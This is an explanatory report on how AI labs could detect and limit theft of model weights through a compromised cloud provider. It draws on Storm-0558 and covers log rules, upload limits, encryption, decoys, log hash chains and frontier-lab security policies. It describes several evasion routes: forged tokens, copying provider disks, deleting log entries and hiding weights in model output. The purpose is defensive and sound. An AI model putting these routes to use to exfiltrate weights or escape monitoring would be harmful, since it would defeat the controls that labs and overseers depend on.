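Suppose an attacker steals a provider's signing key, as Storm-0558 did, and the provider's storage service accepts tokens signed with it. Azure Storage is the closest parallel because it can accept bearer tokens from Microsoft's identity system. (On Amazon's cloud, where customers sign each request, the attacker would need the lab's own secret.)

The attacker forges a token that identifies him as the lab's loading program, which copies weights from storage to the GPU machines. As in the email case, the victim can't see the forgery. The storage service accepts the token and sends him each weight file he requests.

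If the lab has turned on read logging, an entry from the theft would look much like a normal one. The values here are invented, but the fields are from Azure's storage log.

| Field | Normal read | Forged read |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | GetBlob (read a file) | GetBlob |
| File | model-a/part-112 | model-a/part-112 |
| Type of login | Access token | Access token |
| Program's identity | weights-loader | weights-loader |
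| Software name sent by the caller | loader 4.2 | loader 4.2 |
| Caller's address | Lab's private network | Unknown server |
| Data sent | 5 gigabytes | 5 gigabytes |

The attacker chose the program's identity and the software name himself, so both can be right. The address is harder to fake because the file has to reach a machine he controls. A rule like Big Yellow Taxi, which checked only whether the application was familiar, would miss this read. The lab needs to check the program and the network together. If *B* is the set of pairs that normally read weights, then for a log entry *e*:

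alert(*e*) if and only if *e* is a read of a weight file and (program(*e*), network(*e*)) ∉ *B*

This rule fails if the attacker has also broken into one of the lab's machines and sends his requests from there. For that case, the lab can have its machines record each model load in a log outside the provider's cloud, then look for loads that appear only in the provider's log. Some of these will be harmless, such as a load by a lab machine that crashed before it could send its entry. The State Department could not have made this comparison with its mail, because it had no independent record of every message its staff opened.

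Measuring total data read would work much worse. If the lab loads the model 5,000 times on an average day, with a standard deviation of 200, one stolen copy adds only one more load, which is too small an increase to detect.

The rule also has to work quickly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at up to a few trillion parameters. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief would need

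(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. The State Department called Microsoft about a month after Storm-0558's first known access to any victim's mail, and three days after the first known access to its own. Either delay would be far too long here.

The lab would also not know at first that the provider was at fault, because it would see a similar log entry if someone had stolen the loading program's credentials from the lab itself. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks on Microsoft's Azure cloud that used compromised service principals, which are accounts for programs. Labs also have plenty of their own weaknesses. Anthropic, for example, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur). A sensible lab would therefore check its own machines first, much as the British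 investigators collected phones. It could save time by also checking whether a login preceded the read, because a stolen password or secret normally produces one and a forged token doesn't.

### Beneath the storage interface

The storage log records the forged read only because the attacker went through the service that handles customers' requests, which writes the log. An attacker who controls the servers behind that service could copy the files from the disks, or from the spare copies that providers keep in case a disk fails, without leaving an entry in the lab's log. Encryption adds little protection if the provider keeps the key on systems the attacker also controls.

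An attacker could also use the provider's administrative tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even where a provider's staff cannot log in to a customer's machine, the provider can usually shut it down, duplicate it or change its security settings. The customer's administrative log records a duplication by default if the attacker uses the same commands as customers, but it may not if the attacker uses the provider's internal tools.

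An intruder might also tamper with the log. In September 2024 a software fault at Microsoft caused some customers to lose weeks of log records. An intruder who controlled the logging system could delete only the entries about himself, which would be much harder to notice than a general drop in volume.

A lab whose weights were stolen in this way could answer none of the six questions a customer has after a provider failure. It might learn of the theft if a copy of the weights turned up for sale, or if somebody offered a model whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of the lab's own model. A criminal might expose the theft in one of these ways, but an intelligence service could use the model privately for years.

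### The storage link that opened 38 terabytes

Customers can lose track of access they have created to their own cloud storage through ordinary features. In 2020 a Microsoft employee contributing to open-source AI models put a link to a storage account in a public GitHub repository. The link contained what Microsoft (2023) called an "overly-permissive" shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone with the link open the storage. The employee meant to share the models, but the link opened the entire account.

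According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 terabytes of additional private data. It included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed* reported that the data had been open since July 2020. Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, the same week Microsoft was trying to shut Storm-0558 out of its customers' mail. Microsoft cancelled the link two days later and said it had exposed no customer data.

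The link stayed open for almost three years partly because of how such links work. Each storage account has a secret key, *K*. To make a link of this kind, a program takes the permissions, the files covered and the expiry date and computes a signature with a one-way function *f*:

*s* = *f*(*K*, permissions, files, expiry)

The program can do this on an employee's laptop. When someone uses the link, the storage service repeats the calculation and grants access if the results match. Microsoft has no record of the link's creation, so administrators have no list of links to check. According to Best of AI's summary of Wiz's post, such links may never expire and are hard to track and revoke. Revoking one can require replacing *K*, which breaks every other link made with *K*.

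Storm-0558 made its tokens in much the same way with the 2016 key, except that Microsoft's employee was allowed to have the key.

If the customer has switched on Azure's storage log, it records the address of anyone who uses such a link and the fact that they used one. It does not identify the person or program, because the link works for anyone, so a rule that looks for unfamiliar programs cannot detect this access. A simpler rule for weights is to raise an alert whenever anyone reads them through a link, since a lab's loading program doesn't need one.

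ThreatDown's *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed terabytes of sensitive data* also quotes Wiz's warning that an attacker could have put malicious code into the AI models in the account, infecting people who downloaded them. Labs should therefore log changes to their weight files as well as reads. Microsoft responded by expanding the service that scans public code on GitHub for exposed secrets. The service can catch a published link, but not one sent to a colleague in a message.

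Microsoft made this mistake as a cloud customer rather than as a provider. If a company that runs a cloud could overlook such a link for three years, an AI lab could too.

### How weights differ from email

A baseline of normal access should work better for model weights than for email, because only a handful of programs load a finished model, from networks the lab chose, while thousands of people open mailboxes from many places with several programs. If two harmless changes a month, such as a new version of the loading program, set off an alert and a real theft happens once in ten years, fewer than one alert in 200 would be real. That rate is no better than a typical mail rule's, but analysts would get only 24 alerts a year and could spend a full day on each.

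Research makes the baseline less predictable, because people who study, test or adjust a model may copy its weights to new machines with programs they wrote that morning. A lab can restore the baseline by keeping its most sensitive weights away from everyday research, though this slows the research. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters, groups of linked computers, for training and running its most sensitive models. The clusters are meant to make theft harder, but having fewer permitted readers should also make an unusual read easier to spot. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

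Labs also control more of the system than the State Department did. The department rented a finished mail service, so it had only the records that Microsoft chose to share. A lab that rents machines runs its own operating system and loading program, and can log logins, file copies and outgoing traffic without asking the provider. It loses this advantage when the provider runs the model as a service for its own customers, as Amazon does through Bedrock, because the provider may then have the only log of who read the weights. Such services are a large part of the business for Anthropic, which made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the three big clouds.

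The greatest difference is what the victim can still protect after a theft. When Microsoft finally shut Storm-0558 out, the State Department could still protect the emails its staff had yet to write. Once a thief has a complete copy of a model, the lab can't take it back or disable it by changing keys or passwords. The lab's next model may make the stolen one less valuable, but only after months of work.

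An incomplete copy is much less useful to a thief. Large models keep different layers in different files, and a thief who is missing a fifth of them probably cannot run the model properly. In the 27-minute example, an alert that automatically cut off the download within 20 minutes could still prevent the thief from getting a working copy, but one that relied on an analyst to respond could come too late.

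## Protecting model weights without relying on the provider to notice

A thief with access to a 2-terabyte model can copy all of it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 27 minutes, far sooner than the provider is likely to notice. A lab can do little to make its provider notice faster, but it can slow the copying, keep the files unreadable for longer, and set its own alarms.

### How slow the copy would have to be

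A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The State Department noticed the intrusion two days after the first known access to its mail. For a copy of the model to take two days, the line out of the data centre could carry no more than

(1.6 × 10¹³ bits) / (2 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 93 megabits a second

which is slower than many home internet connections. The other delays of 2023 give stricter limits.

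| Delay in 2023 | Days | Highest transfer rate | Data out per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's first known access to its detection (13 to 15 June) | 2 | 93 Mbit/s | 1,000 GB |
| Commerce's first known access to Microsoft's notice (6 to 23 June) | 17 | 11 Mbit/s | 118 GB |
| The group's first known server to State's detection (15 May to 15 June) | 31 | 6 Mbit/s | 65 GB |

The 31 days may be slightly too long, because Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the first malicious activity came some days after the group set up that server. But all three delays end when somebody learned of the intrusion, and the theft continued after that. Microsoft says it shut the group out of organisations' mail on 27 June, 43 days after the first server appeared. To make copying the weights take longer than the whole campaign, the transfer limit would have to be 4.3 megabits a second.

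### What a limit costs in operation

The limit has to let the lab's customers receive their answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a forum post on this defence, puts OpenAI's output at about 1 terabyte of text a day. The loosest limit in the table, 93 megabits a second, would carry almost exactly that much, with nothing to spare for busy hours. The strictest would carry about a fifteenth of it. A commenter on the post put the output at 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre per day. At 10 terabytes a day, a thief who took over the line could copy the model in under five hours. These are guesses by outsiders, but they suggest that a large lab could make the theft take hours or a couple of days, not the month that Storm-0558 had.

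A lab that spreads its service over many sites has to add up the limits of every site that one intruder could reach. If ten data centres each have a tenth of the original limit, a thief inside the provider's systems can take a different tenth of the model from each and copy the whole model as quickly as before.

A thief who used the whole line would block customers' answers, and somebody would quickly notice. To stay hidden, he can use only the spare capacity. If the limit is 93 megabits a second and customers use 70, he has 23 left, and copying the weights takes about eight days. A lab can therefore slow a hidden theft considerably by setting the limit close to its normal traffic, but customers will get slower answers when demand jumps.

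Compression helps both sides. Suppose the lab sends *V* terabytes of text a day and shrinks it by a factor *t* before it leaves, so that it can lower the limit by the same factor. The thief shrinks the weights, of size *S*, by a factor *c*. The copy then takes

days = (*S* / *c*) / (*V* / *t*) = (*S* × *t*) / (*c* × *V*)

If both sides compress fourfold, the answer for *S* = 2 and *V* = 1 is still two days. The lab gains only if its text shrinks more than the weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that it usually does, and suggests having the most capable models send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that a thief may accept a slightly worse copy that is much smaller. A limit calculated from the uncompressed size is therefore too generous. The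 same paper finds that theft becomes much easier when the system also produces data-heavy output other than text, and proposes physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output.

A thief might also disguise the weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking outgoing answers for hidden weights and letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request. The thief would then have to send requests from outside to receive each piece, and the lab could investigate the accounts that sent them.

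### Who holds the valve

An upload limit does not depend on anyone detecting an attack. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that such a limit could work even against an attacker who had completely taken over the servers running the model, and that it is relatively simple to enforce.

In a rented data centre, though, the provider usually owns the network equipment. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* describes Amazon's tools for restricting outbound traffic and says customers often leave that traffic open by default. Those tools are worth using against a thief who has broken into the lab, but a thief who controls the provider's management systems could raise the limit or copy the files from storage without going through the lab's machines.

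*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter design. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants labs to be able to withstand the most capable state hackers by 2028 or 2029. Every machine that handles the weights sits in a closed area in a single building, and hardware caps how much data can leave, except on encrypted disks carried by hand. According to the draft, this could make training across several sites infeasible. It gives one example of a workaround, exchanging updates by disk once a day, but labels it speculative.

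Limits on outbound bandwidth are already in use, at least in part. Anthropic listed such controls among the protections it introduced in May 2025 against attackers without state backing. How low a limit should be is still unsettled, and Thiergart and colleagues do not give a number.

### Keys that the provider does not hold

Providers encrypt stored files but usually keep the keys too, so a thief inside the provider may get both. A lab can instead keep the keys on its own hardware or with another company.

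In the weaker arrangement, the provider's storage service still decrypts the files but must send a request to the lab's key server each time. Amazon sells this as External Key Store and Google as External Key Manager. The lab gets its own record of every request and can refuse all of them at once. But the provider briefly handles the readable files, and a request made with a forged token looks the same at the key server as one from the lab's own program.

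The lab is safer if it encrypts the weight files before uploading them and decrypts them only on the machines that run the model. Someone who read the storage account with a forged token, or copied the provider's disks, would get nothing usable. Encrypting email this way would have been awkward for the State Department, because a mail service has to read messages to search them or filter spam. The lab loses little by encrypting its weights, since a storage service never needs to read them.

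The lab still has to trust the provider's machines, because decryption puts both the key and the weights in memory that the host can read. It also has to keep its own key server running, since the model can't load anywhere if that server fails. Each backup copy of the key gives attackers another chance to steal it.

### GPUs that keep the host out

Confidential computing is the only one of these measures that protects the weights while the model is running, and the chips on sale do this only partly. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on a protected area in the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. The researchers want the GPU itself to block access by the host, whatever software the host is running. Commercial guarantees also exclude physical attacks. This is a serious gap here because the provider's technicians can open the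 rack.

A compromised host might also get data out of a chip that it cannot read directly. The host schedules the work, so it could run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, even though each operation is harmless by itself. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the chip's built-in software check the order of the tasks. Alternatively, a lab could allow only large, ready-made programs that it has already checked for leaks. This needs no help from the chip maker but is more work for the lab.

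Chip makers need years to build in such features before production starts, so labs that want them in 2029 need to ask now. Until then, confidential computing makes theft by the provider's remote administrators much harder but protects less against someone with physical access.

### Decoy files

A lab can store a decoy folder that looks like a valuable model and that no legitimate program ever opens. Any read of it is then suspicious, whichever identity appears in the log. This avoids the main weakness of rules based on normal behaviour, which can miss an attacker who uses a forged token to imitate the loading program perfectly.

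Decoys also work well with transfer limits. Suppose a thief sees five 2-terabyte model folders, four of them fake. If he picks at random, he has a one-in-five chance of starting with the real one, and each wrong choice takes two days to download at 93 megabits a second. A thief can avoid the decoys by first watching which folder the lab's machines load.

A decoy's alarm normally depends on the provider's storage log, so a thief who copies the disks won't set it off. The lab can avoid this by leaving among the files a working password for a server that it runs elsewhere only for this purpose. The server records any attempt to use the password. The lab has to leave the password unencrypted so that the thief can read it.

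Labs have good reason not to discuss their decoys, so it is hard to know how many use them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also examines forensic watermarks, hidden marks that identify a stolen model. If a lab gave each provider a differently marked copy, the mark on a leaked copy could show which provider to investigate first, though only after the theft.

### Copies of the logs

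Anyone who controls the provider's cloud can alter or delete a log that exists only there. CISA and the FBI advised organisations in 2023 to gather their logs in one system for monitoring, and noted that agencies could meet their retention rules by moving logs out of the cloud. If a customer copies its logs out every minute, an intruder who deletes the originals an hour later won't remove the copies already sent.

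The lab can also make deletions visible by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *eᵢ* is the new entry and *f* is a one-way function. Removing an entry changes every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the logging system could recalculate the whole chain, so the lab has to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere he cannot reach.

None of this helps with events the provider never recorded, or with entries it loses before anyone copies them, as Microsoft did in September 2024. The most trustworthy records are the ones the lab's own machines write.

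Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Using AI could reduce the number of analysts the lab needs to read its logs. The central store would have to sit outside the provider's cloud to survive a provider failure.

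### What a contract can add

In July 2023 CISA and the FBI advised organisations to check that their cloud contracts cover the security controls the customer considers appropriate, monitoring and logging of provider-managed systems, monitoring of the provider's activity in the customer's network and connections to it, and notification of confirmed or suspected activity.

The logging clause would have helped Storm-0558's victims most, if it had given them the mailbox log. Monitoring the provider's connections would have found nothing, because the group forged its tokens on its own machines and never entered the customers' networks. A notification clause could have shortened the Commerce Department's 17 days of exposure by a week at most, because Microsoft did not suspect a breach until the State Department called on 16 June, ten days in.

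A lab that has promised a provider $100 billion can ask for more than an ordinary customer can. On a campus that serves only that lab, the provider could let it install its own limiter on the outbound line and send its own inspectors, without changing anything for other customers. The lab could demand notice within hours and the provider's full internal logs, whereas the Commerce Department got only portions. It could also ask for evidence of the age of the oldest signing key the provider still accepts. Thiergart and colleagues recommend writing security features into contracts for AI chips and testing a sample before accepting delivery. If the provider buys the chips, the lab has to get these terms into its rental contract instead.

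Changes to shared systems are harder to get. A provider is unlikely to rebuild its identity system for one tenant, though it might agree to a separate signing key. The labs also need scarce computing power and can't easily leave a provider. Outsiders don't know what the labs have obtained from their providers. When a critic asked about Anthropic's arrangements, the company's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

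Even a generous contract can only promise money after a theft.

### How the published frameworks treat the provider

RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for model weights in 2024. The levels rank attackers by skill and resources, up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. On this scale, a break-in through the provider is one more route an attacker of a given strength might take. Thiergart and colleagues build on level 5 and address such break-ins most directly, since they require chips to protect the weights even when the host is compromised. Their document is a voluntary first draft.

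The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires each signatory to specify which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. Whether to include a state-backed group that has broken into the cloud provider is largely up to the signatory.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more specific about which attackers it left out. Its ASL-3 standard, which protects models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, covered attacks by criminals and corporate espionage teams, and untargeted state hacking. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new methods of attack, so it would not have covered a repeat of Storm-0558 aimed at Anthropic's weights. The stated reason was that the models would add little to what such attackers could already do, which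 is sensible for weapons but does not address theft of the weights.

The standard also excluded "sophisticated insiders", an exclusion that Anthropic widened in May 2025. Habryka, who wrote the forum post comparing a lab's security with its provider's, argued that an executive at Amazon or Google is not an insider at Anthropic, so a theft he ordered would count as corporate espionage and break the commitment. An Anthropic employee disagreed, saying he took "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights. Habryka estimated that this wider reading could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. The employee doubted that thousands had such access, but conceded that he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems that process weights. Clinton said that the ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud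 environment. Habryka's reading of the wording is more convincing, because few readers would count a cloud provider's staff as insiders at its customer.

The 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry secure its more dangerous models at roughly RAND's level 4, which would include defending against ordinary operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund ambitious security research. For models that can automate research, the policy says companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Anthropic would not have to guard its models against Google, which rents computers to Anthropic and builds a competing model.
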